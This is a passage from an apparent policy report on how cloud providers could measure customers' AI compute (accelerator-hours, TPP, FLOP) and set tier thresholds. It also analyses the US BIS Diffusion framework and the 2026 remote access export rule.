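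Because the audit is fairly intrusive, Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting it to customers in high-risk jurisdictions who use more than some number of accelerator-hours in a quarter. The provider knows accelerator-hours exactly, so it can use them to choose the customers whose FLOP it must estimate. Starting with accelerator-hours also suits customer tiers. If a tier's boundary is set in accelerator-hours, the provider can show a customer the invoice that put it over the boundary, whereas a customer could dispute a FLOP boundary by arguing about utilisation.

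### Idle chips and unknown utilisation

Customers pay for a reserved cluster whether or not they use it. Start-ups may reserve chips before their data is ready, and large companies may keep spare machines for busy days. Their accelerator-hour totals are correct, but any FLOP estimate that assumes normal use will be too high. A customer could reasonably object to an estimate of training compute that includes idle chips. It has less reason to object to a capacity threshold, since it could have used the chips at any time.

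Even busy chips vary widely in how much of their peak speed they achieve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. The 2.8 million H100-hours in the example above could therefore mean fewer than 10²³ operations or about 9 × 10²⁴. A default of 40 percent would understate the work of the most efficient customers by a factor of a little over two, and could overstate the work of the least efficient ones by a factor of 40 or more. A bad default would mostly burden customers who did little computation but had to answer questions anyway.

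*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is about developers counting their own compute, and it offers a sensible way to handle such gaps. Developers could make reasonable estimates when they can't get exact figures, but they might have to document and justify them, and regulators could publish approved methods and acceptable error margins. Providers could do the same. With a published margin, a customer estimated at 5 percent over a boundary would know that its position was uncertain and could supply better data.

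### Which operations count

Two honest parties can also disagree about the FLOP in a training run because they count different things. Chips often save memory during training by repeating calculations instead of storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a data centre operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when these repeats brought the chips' total to 1.5 × 10²⁵. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the *model FLOP* that the training needs in principle from the *hardware FLOP* that the chips perform.

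A provider reading the chips' counters sees hardware FLOP, while a developer describing its model will probably give model FLOP. If the boundary were 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator in the example could truthfully claim to be below it even though the counters showed a higher total. Utilisation rates have the same ambiguity. If the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at peak speed, the run's utilisation was 60 percent in hardware FLOP and 40 percent in model FLOP. A rule that uses FLOP therefore has to specify which kind.

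A provider can also miscount operations by assuming the wrong number format. The examples so far assume 16-bit numbers, but an H100 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about 1,979 trillion instead of 990 trillion. A customer who trains at 8 bits can do the same number of operations in half the hours, so a provider that converts those hours at the 16-bit speed will report half the true figure. If the customer uses 32-bit numbers, the provider's figure will be too high. The ceiling discussed earlier also depends on the format, so a provider that doesn't know the format should halve the ceiling, to about 14 million H100-hours for 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues list unusual number formats among the ways a customer might try to disguise AI training.

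This problem is much smaller when capacity is measured in TPP, because TPP already includes the bit length. An H100, for example, has the same TPP at 8 and 16 bits. But some chips are especially fast at low precision, and dividing their headline TPP by 16 will overstate their speed on 16-bit work.

### New chip types

Accelerator-hours treat all accelerators alike, and newer ones do more in an hour. The National Law Review guide gives approximate TPP figures for several chips, from which it follows how much an hour on each is worth:

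| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 TPP | H100-hours equal to one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 3.4 |

A customer who moves from H100s to B200s could do the same work in fewer than half the hours and so drop below a boundary. Weighting each hour by the chip's TPP largely fixes this and needs only a published list of chips. But two customers with equal weighted hours may still get different amounts of useful work from them. For example, the H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory, which helps it run large models.

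### Shared chips and managed services

Some providers rent out fractions of an accelerator. A provider that counted each fraction as a whole chip would overstate its smallest customers' use. The provider can correct this from its own records. The error matters little for the largest customers because, as Heim and colleagues note, large AI jobs run on machines dedicated to one customer.

With a managed service, the provider may have no accelerator-hours to count for a customer, because the chips running a hosted model may serve several customers at once. If the provider counts only rented accelerators, it will record that customer's use as zero. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* notes that developers often don't know how much compute their queries to another company's closed system use, and suggests estimating it from context and the market value of compute.

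A customer's bill gives a rough estimate of compute use. If an accelerator-hour costs $5, a customer who spends $1 million on a hosted model has bought at most 200,000 hours, and probably far fewer, because the price also covers the model, staff and profit. If the provider sells below cost, the estimate could be too low instead. Energy use could provide another estimate. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways to govern AI models in use, data centres already have the power meters and chip telemetry to measure it, but none of the vendors surveyed sells energy monitoring for individual requests. All companies that host models track their costs, but their accounts don't separate energy from equipment costs.

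Compute use is easier to measure in managed training, where the provider takes a customer's data and starts the training job itself. The provider's logs record how many chips the job used and for how long, so it can convert the customer's use into accelerator-hours and add them to the total.

### Bare-metal servers and colocation

On a bare-metal server, the customer controls the software that would report how busy the chips are. The provider knows which machines it handed over and for how long, and Heim and colleagues point out that the provider keeps control of the network. It can therefore calculate the customer's capacity and accelerator-hours exactly, but has to estimate FLOP from power and network traffic. Bare-metal servers also appeal to customers training large models, so a provider may have the poorest utilisation data for the customers whose FLOP matters most.

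In a colocation arrangement, the customer installs its own machines in someone else's building and rents only space, power and cooling. The building's operator doesn't even have hours of use to count and may not know which chips are in the racks, so it has to estimate compute from the customer's electricity use.

According to the National Law Review guide, BIS guidance of May 2025 encouraged exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10 megawatts could run at most about 14,000 of them, and fewer in practice because cooling and the rest of the servers also need power. A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts but has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so an operator who assumed H100s in a building full of B200s would understate the tenant's capacity by more than a third.

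The electricity meter also can't show what kind of computing the tenant is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls a facility's power consumption a coarse proxy for compute that can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study reports how often a method based on power alone would mistake one for the other. An operator could reasonably use the meter to choose which tenants to ask about their chips, but not to assign tenants a tier.

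### Resold capacity

When a customer resells compute, the provider measures the total correctly but attributes it to the wrong customer. Suppose a provider rents 2,000 accelerators to a reseller, which rents 100 to each of 20 companies. The provider records the reseller as one customer with 2,000 accelerators and has no record of the 20 companies. If one of those companies also rents 100 accelerators from each of nine other resellers, it has 1,000 in total, but each reseller records only 100.

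The provider can fix this only if the reseller reports each final user's capacity and hours, under a name that the provider can match with other records. US law now gives some providers a reason to ask for these figures, because the remote access rule counts capacity that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that data centre operators may need to know more about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity, and warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to that information.

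## Chip-volume thresholds in two US export rules

BIS has issued two US export rules that make legal duties depend on an amount of aggregate TPP. The Diffusion framework of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips companies in most countries could receive. The remote access rule of November 2026 sets how much compute data centres outside the United States can rent to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries before a licence is required. Neither rule sorts cloud customers into tiers, but for each BIS had to choose a quantity, a boundary and someone to do the counting.

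### The Diffusion framework

The United States already required licences to send advanced chips to China and some other countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, extended this requirement to the whole world and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. It also created exceptions that varied by country and quantity.

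Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, compares the result to the rationing system of the Allied Powers in the First World War. The United States and a group of close allies had almost unrestricted access. China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries had none. Dozens of countries fell in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. For companies from these middle countries, access depended on volume:

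| Who faced the limit | Limit | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One recipient without a licence | 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year | 1,700 |
| One middle country | 790,000,000 TPP | 50,000 |
| The same country, after its government gave the US certain assurances | 1,580,000,000 TPP | 100,000 |
| One "national validated end user" | More than six times the basic country limit | 300,000 or more |

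The annual allowance for a single recipient is the closest equivalent to a tier boundary for customers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes it as a way to allow amounts of compute too low to pose significant national security risks. The recipient could buy from any number of exporters if the total stayed within the limit. According to the text published by BIS, the recipient had to email the agency after receiving the full amount, and exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. A summary on JD Supra adds that the recipient had to supply a certification before using the exception.

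A Polish university that bought 1,000 H100s in March would have needed no licence, though the exporter would have had to notify BIS before shipping them. If the university had wanted another 1,000 from a different supplier in October, its total for the year would have been about 31.7 million TPP. The second order would have needed a licence unless the university cut it to 699 chips or waited until January.

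An exporter can't see what its competitors have sold to the same customer, just as a cloud provider can't see its customers' accounts elsewhere. BIS therefore made the recipient track the total. A cloud rule could likewise require customers to declare their total use across all providers, but the customers whose totals mattered most would have the strongest reason to understate them.

Each country limit was an allocation covering all advanced chips sent to that country over a set period. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the limit at 790,000,000 TPP, doubled for governments that offered assurances. Companies seeking a licence for a country with an allocation had to calculate the TPP of their shipments there, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

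A company with bigger plans could apply to become a *validated end user*. Once BIS approved it, the company could build data centres without a licence for each shipment. National validated end users could build in particular places up to a particular scale. Universal status was for companies from the United States and certain allied countries, which had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced-chip compute in those countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. These shares were based on all the chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, and the company had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. A cloud company whose group owned 10 billion TPP could therefore have installed at most 700 million TPP in India, or about 44,000 H100s.

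All these limits applied to chips and the companies that received them. A data centre could have bought 1,700 H100s under the annual allowance, and its total would have been the same whether it rented them to one customer or a thousand.

### Why BIS abandoned it

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS said it wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trustworthy companies and countries access to large clusters. It also claimed that the framework would address only the starkest risks and leave the vast majority of AI technology alone.

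The Semiconductor Industry Association called that claim "simply incorrect" in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025). It objected that a worldwide licensing regime with country quotas would cover a vast array of mainstream products, including consumer products and older chips, regardless of how the buyer used them or how small its cluster was.

The annual allowance partly addresses the complaint about cluster size, since a buyer of a few hundred chips would have needed no licence. The complaint is stronger against the country limits. Hughes Hubbard & Reed expected importers in each middle-tier country to race each other for the national quota. A company that ordered in December might have been refused chips that an identical company received in January, because other companies had used up the quota in the meantime. A tier boundary for cloud customers avoids this problem if it depends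 only on what each customer does.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. That month, amid protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the remote access rule removed most of it. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure during that time which parts still applied. Because BIS never enforced the limits, there is no record of whether recipients would have reported their totals honestly or how many would have stopped just short of the allowance.

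The 10-megawatt marker in BIS's May 2025 guidance is far coarser than the later threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The 758 H100s needed to exceed that threshold together draw at most about half a megawatt, so a data centre could rent that many to a Chinese company and still be a small fraction of the 10-megawatt size. The marker also covers the whole building, while the later threshold covers only the part that certain customers use.

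### What the remote access rule requires

By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell.

The remote access rule tries to stop such rentals by controlling the supply of chips to the data centres. Under § 744.24, a new section of the US export regulations, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips or servers, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for the use or benefit of "covered companies". These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed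 country. There are more than 20 such countries, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies companies in China as the main target.

Suppose a server maker plans to ship 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Portugal, which has agreed to rent 800 of them to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 800 chips have about 12.7 million TPP, so the server maker needs a licence. As the rule is worded, the requirement covers all 2,000 chips because the data centre receiving them will provide the restricted access. BIS offers no licence exceptions and decides each application case by case. Its policy is stricter for direct sales of most advanced chips to covered companies, where it presumes it will refuse.

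The threshold is based on the capacity a customer can access. A covered company that rents 800 H100s for a month exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, even though the second company uses far more compute.

BIS set the new threshold at less than half of the Diffusion framework's annual allowance, and WilmerHale expects more companies to reach it. But the allowance covered every advanced chip that a recipient bought in a year, while the new threshold covers only access by covered companies. A Portuguese data centre with 100,000 H100s and no such customers therefore doesn't reach it.

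The rule also applies when the data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a covered company, helps train them, or provides models to it. Suppose a French company rents 1,000 H100s and sells a finished model to a retailer in Shanghai. If the chip supplier or the data centre knows about the sale, it has to consider how much of the French company's compute, if any, is "for" the retailer.

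An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because the rule adds up access across sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If a covered company rents 300 H100s at each of three such sites, it has access to 900. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) draws the same conclusion about splitting capacity. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the compute that serves covered companies from the rest.

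A data centre may buy chips lawfully for European customers and rent them to a covered company two years later. BIS treats this as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence even if the chips never leave their racks. Whoever has the chips must get the licence, including an operator that played no part in importing them. Suppliers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this rule in advance. An operator therefore has to monitor how much its covered customers rent throughout the life of the chips.

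Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the operator must have the licence by then, not just an application. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose. WilmerHale takes BIS to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, which seems the natural reading.

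**Recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to compute that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. BIS says these systems pose less of a threat. The software must do nothing else, and a system that generates text, images or other new content doesn't qualify. The supplier has to report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it performed. Katten warns that the exemption conflicts with a passage in the rule's preamble, which says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence.

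The exclusion depends on what a customer uses the chips for, which is the fact about customers that providers find hardest to verify. A company could run a recommender system during the day and train a chatbot on the same chips at night. Training the chatbot would disqualify it from the exclusion but wouldn't change the amount of compute on its bill.

Another part of the rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the quantity or end user, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month.

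### Checking the data centre's customers

A supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the restricted use, so it might avoid asking questions. BIS guards against this by counting awareness of a high probability as "knowledge", as the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal did, and by setting out in a note to the new section what suppliers must find out.

A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own "know your customer" checks and be able to give it to BIS. This includes whether any of the data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. According to the preamble, the aim is to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag and is presumed to know of a prohibited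 use unless it resolves the problem before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the same applies if the data centre is unable to provide the information. A small operator that has never asked its customers who owns them therefore raises the same red flag as one that is hiding something.

BIS can therefore influence foreign cloud providers without regulating how they sign up customers. A provider in Portugal that wants to keep buying American chips has to check its customers because its suppliers will ask for the results. Suppliers have the most influence just before a sale and less once the chips arrive, though the provider remains liable for changes of use and will probably want more chips later.

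In the three-tier scheme described earlier, a provider looks at how much compute a customer uses and then decides whether to ask about its owners. The remote access rule reverses this order, because a data centre has to know who owns its customers to find out whose compute counts towards the threshold. The note covers "any" customers, with no exemption for small ones. The threshold determines when a supplier or operator needs a licence, but has little effect on which customers the data centre must identify.

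A data centre could still use volume to decide which customers to check first. A customer renting one H100 uses 0.13 percent of the threshold, so a mistake about who owns that customer would rarely matter, whereas a customer renting 700 could put the data centre over the limit almost by itself. How safe it is to neglect small customers depends on whether the data centre has to add their chips together.

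### One customer or all of them?

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same Portuguese data centre. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million, well above it. Does a supplier need a licence to send the data centre more chips?

The rule doesn't make clear whether to count the chips available to each covered company separately or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the restricted access in its summary as a supply of compute to "companies", but in its fuller explanation as access "to or for an entity". The definition of aggregate TPP calls for adding up the chips in a group, which fits either reading.

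Law firms have interpreted the rule differently. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies within the IFR's scope" receive, which suggests a single total for all of them. Katten describes the threshold as compute for "a" company from a restricted country, and advises operators to track the amount allocated to each customer group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not make clear whether operators must combine the access of separate restricted customers.

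The rule's purpose gives some support to each reading. BIS says it wants to prevent access to enough computing power to train or run advanced models. Three unrelated companies with 300 chips each don't have that much, so counting them separately makes sense. But a limit for each company would let several companies cooperate on one model while each rented 757 H100s, one chip short of the threshold. The provisions on linked data centres show that BIS was worried about splitting.

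Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will add up the TPP of all its covered customers, because that total can never be lower than any one customer's. The operator may then have to turn away a small Chinese start-up because a larger Chinese customer has already taken up most of the 12,000,000 TPP.

Whether the threshold applies to each company or to a data centre's customers combined affects how well the rule serves as a precedent for customer tiers. A threshold for each company is a kind of tier boundary, since a company reaches it through its own use. A combined threshold is a quota for the data centre. It has the same drawback as the Diffusion framework's country limits, because how one customer is treated depends on what others have rented.

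### The older 50 percent control

A control that BIS introduced in November 2023 requires a licence to send advanced chips outside the arms-embargoed countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them or in Macau. In the preamble to the remote access rule, BIS says that "for" has always covered deliveries to such a company and also cases in which the company is the direct or indirect buyer, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre's capacity, with more than 50 percent of the total compute.

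The two controls catch different data centres:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s that one covered company rents | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | More than 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | Yes | No |

A customer's percentage share of a data centre's chips is a poor measure of what the customer can do. A covered company that rents six of the ten chips in a very small data centre has a primary share but couldn't train a large model. The company in the last row, which rents 2,000 chips, is a minor customer but has enough compute to train one. The percentage does help identify data centres that exist mainly to serve one restricted company, which might have arranged for somebody else to own the building. But a cloud provider that wanted to tier its customers by risk would learn little from each customer's share of the provider's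 total capacity.

The history of the control makes BIS's reading open to dispute. In the earlier regulation, BIS gave the example of a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China but located elsewhere, so the company receiving the chips was Chinese. The Diffusion framework later moved the part of the control covering the more powerful chips to another section, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework, exporters had some reason to wonder what remained of the control.

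On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company needs a licence to export advanced chips to firms with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the firms themselves are elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the framework, so the decision not to enforce the framework didn't suspend it. The guidance was about exports "to" such firms. Less than six months later, BIS said that renting them most of a data centre had required a licence since 2023.

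The wording supports BIS's reading, since "for" a company is broader than "to" it. But the National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly extend to delivering compute as a service, and mocks the idea that the prohibition had been there unnoticed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". Operators who relied on the narrower reading could face serious consequences, because BIS now tells companies to disclose violations voluntarily. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing.

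### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS had long advised that rented computing power fell outside its export rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, and concludes that the new rule narrows it considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

The Remote Access Security Act is meant to give BIS clear power over such rentals by extending export controls to foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill's passage in the House partly to a perceived gap in BIS's powers. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026. If it doesn't pass before the outgoing Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have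 to be reintroduced.

BIS had argued for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the law. WilmerHale finds it notable that the agency has now acted without one, and says it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

The rule is easiest to defend where a supplier is about to ship chips. Exporting hardware is clearly within BIS's powers, and export rules have long taken into account what the recipient will do with the goods. The rule is harder to defend when chips are already installed and only the customer changes, because BIS has to call this a "transfer" although the operator still has the same chips in the same building. The 90-day provision for existing customers is harder still to justify. WilmerHale note that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that the new licence would lift for the data centre.

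BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

The rule is already binding, but BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key issues for companies to raise. BIS could change either in a final rule, so 12,000,000 TPP is a provisional figure for anyone designing customer tiers.

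### Data centres inside the United States

The remote access rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A chip that a cloud company buys and installs in Virginia has not left the United States, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover compute rented from American data centres. A covered company could therefore rent 800 H100s in Virginia without triggering this rule, even though somebody would have to obtain a licence for it to rent them in Portugal. Other laws, such as sanctions, might still prevent the Virginia deal. The Diffusion framework's limits also concerned chips abroad.

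The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have made American providers verify their foreign customers wherever the servers were, but the Department never finalized it. The Remote Access Security Act might fill part of the gap. US export regulations already apply to goods inside the country, and the bill would extend them to foreign persons' remote use of those goods. It would still leave out American customers, including most of the developers that Egan and Heim wanted providers to check when they proposed a threshold in 2023.

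## Where to set the boundaries and how many customers would cross them

BIS set a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP in the remote access rule for one group of customers. A provider that wants to sort all its customers by compute has to pick its own numbers, and the researchers who recommend thresholds give only limited help. Egan and Heim proposed one figure, the FLOP used to train the leading models of 2023. Avellar and Grunewald leave the amounts unspecified, suggesting that closer checks might cover any buyer of X restricted chips within 12 months, or any cloud customer using more than Y accelerator-hours in a quarter.

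### Four ways to choose a number

A provider can **match a legal threshold** from a law about AI models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, point to the EU AI Act, which imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". That category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual American figure has been 10²⁶ FLOP, which appeared in President Biden's 2023 order and in the Diffusion framework's control on model weights. A provider that starts close checks at a legal threshold will tend to investigate the developers that regulators already care about, and it can easily explain the number to customers. Egan and Heim describe providers as a natural checkpoint for laws of this kind.

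The legal threshold applies to the compute used for one model, but the provider bills the customer for all of its compute. Kumar and Manning assume that 40 percent of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models that developers release. The rest goes into experiments, answering users' requests and other work. A customer with that mix would have used only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its model when its total reached 10²⁵, so the provider would investigate a developer whose model was well under the European threshold.

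Legal thresholds can also be inconsistent with each other. In September 2024 BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that developers of large AI models and owners of large computing clusters report to it every quarter. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the thresholds were 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster with network links of 300 gigabits per second or faster, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Heim and Egan calculated in 2023 that 48,000 H100s could train a 10²⁶-operation model in 60 days, so a provider that copied only the cluster threshold would miss some customers the model threshold was meant to cover.

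Laws also change. President Trump revoked the order behind the 2024 proposal, and BIS never enforced the Diffusion framework, so a provider that had tied its tiers to American law would have lost its reference point within two years.

The provider can leave a safety margin by setting its boundary below the legal threshold, so that it notices customers before they reach it. Egan and Heim want providers to monitor use continuously and move customers into full checks as they approach the threshold, which requires a lower boundary for starting those checks.

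How much lower the boundary should be depends on how far the provider could underestimate a customer's compute. Utilisation in large training runs ranges from about 20 to 60 percent, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI. A provider that assumes 40 percent when the true figure is 60 undercounts by a factor of 1.5. If it also assumes 16-bit numbers when the customer trains at 8 bits, it undercounts by another factor of 2. If the customer splits its work equally among three providers, each sees only a third of it, which adds a factor of 3. Together, these three factors multiply to 9, so a provider would need a boundary of about 10²⁵ to catch a run of 10²⁶ in that case.

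These errors will rarely all happen together, and a margin that covers all of them brings in many customers who don't intend to go further. A provider can choose a smaller margin that allows for only one or two of the errors, but choosing it involves a lot of guesswork.

A provider could **investigate its largest customers**, either the top 100 or however many account for 80 percent of its compute. A few checks could cover most of the compute if it is spread among customers about as unevenly as it is among AI models. By Kumar and Manning's figures, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 90 percent of the compute that went into training notable AI models in 2023. All the models less than a hundredth of Gemini Ultra's size used about 1 percent combined.

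Covering a fixed share of compute can require quite different numbers of checks from year to year, though. The largest model accounted for 46 percent of the year's training compute in 2020 and 15 percent in 2022. To cover half the total, a regulator would have had to include at least two models in 2020 and at least four in 2022.

Ranking also makes a customer's tier depend on what other customers do, which was the objection to the Diffusion framework's country limits. A company might drop out of the top 100 because a larger one signed up, even if its own compute use stayed the same. Each provider can rank only its own customers, so the tenth-largest customer of a small provider might rent 20 accelerators while the two-hundredth-largest customer of a very large one rents thousands. Ranking customers across the industry would require someone to collect every provider's figures.

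**A provider can also work backwards from the number of checks its staff can do well.** If it has ten analysts who can each investigate 20 customers a year, it sets the boundary just below its 200th-largest customer. This avoids a backlog of unread files, which is a danger for governments as well as companies. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and they think even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for it for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap.

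A boundary based on how many customers analysts can review depends on the budget, and a provider that would prefer to ask fewer questions can hire fewer analysts. It is better to choose the boundary for another reason, then check whether the analysts can handle the customers who cross it. If a boundary of 10²⁵ FLOP would send 900 customers to ten analysts, the provider may have to raise the boundary or hire more analysts.

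### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Whichever method a provider uses, the boundary will not suit the market for long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short notes, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a boundary set at 1 percent of a quarter's chip sales would equal 0.06 percent of a quarter's sales three years later. The largest training runs have grown faster, by about 4.6 times a year in the trend Epoch AI extrapolates.

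The consequences for a FLOP threshold appear in Kumar and Manning's forecast, published in April 2025. They first projected how much compute the world would use for AI, growing by about 4.1 times a year. They then assigned 40 percent of it to training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027, and divided that among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Running the model 1,000 times gave them a range for each year:

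| Models above the threshold by the end of | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Each cell gives the median followed by the 90 percent interval. A regulator that prepared in 2025 for a few models above 10²⁶ would have about 80 by the end of 2028.

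Epoch AI reached similar figures with a different method. It projected the cost of the largest training cluster, calculated how large a run that cluster could perform, and estimated how many other models developers would train at each fraction of that size. It forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and over 200 by 2030. The two forecasts are not independent, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for being notable.

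Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their 90 percent interval. This is weaker support than a test on new data would give, because they had used data from the same years to set up the model.

More models pass a fixed FLOP threshold each year, and the models below it also become more capable. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a developer who stayed just under 10²⁵ FLOP could, after three years, get results that had previously taken about 6 to 150 times as much compute. The threshold would therefore have to rise to keep the number of customers over it from growing, but fall to keep covering the same capabilities.

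A boundary set in unweighted accelerator-hours also loosens as chips improve, because the same number of hours provides more compute. At the rate Epoch AI forecasts, the compute allowed below the boundary would grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, or nearly three over three years.

### Keeping the number current

The obvious remedy is to review the boundary regularly, as Egan and Heim recommend. In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department expected to update the technical conditions for reporting as technology advanced. Reviewers can consider things that no formula includes, such as a new attack method or a better defence, but they can also postpone the review. If chip sales keep growing by 2.5 times a year, a boundary that officials review every two years will fall behind by a factor of about six between reviews, and further if political disagreement delays a review.

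Avellar and Grunewald suggest tying the boundary to a known quantity, such as the amount of compute the industry produces in a year, so that the checks don't gradually cover too many customers. If the boundary starts at 10 million H100-hours a quarter and production grows 2.5-fold each year, the boundary rises to 25 million the next year and 62.5 million the year after. It can be adjusted without a hearing, and customers can predict roughly where it will be.

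An index needs an agreed production figure, which chip makers would have to supply or an outside body would have to estimate. Sales can also change sharply, as they did when they surged in 2023. If sales halved, the boundary would halve too, and customers whose use had not changed would face closer checks. A regulator could limit this effect by averaging over several years or by never lowering the boundary.

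A more serious problem is that a rising boundary adds to the effect of better algorithms. After three years of growth at 2.5 times a year, the boundary would be about 16 times as high. With the algorithmic progress that Epoch AI cites, a customer just below it could train a model that would have required 90 to 2,300 times the original boundary at the start of that period. Indexing would keep the number of checks manageable, but it would be a poor choice for a government trying to keep one particular capability from people who would misuse it.

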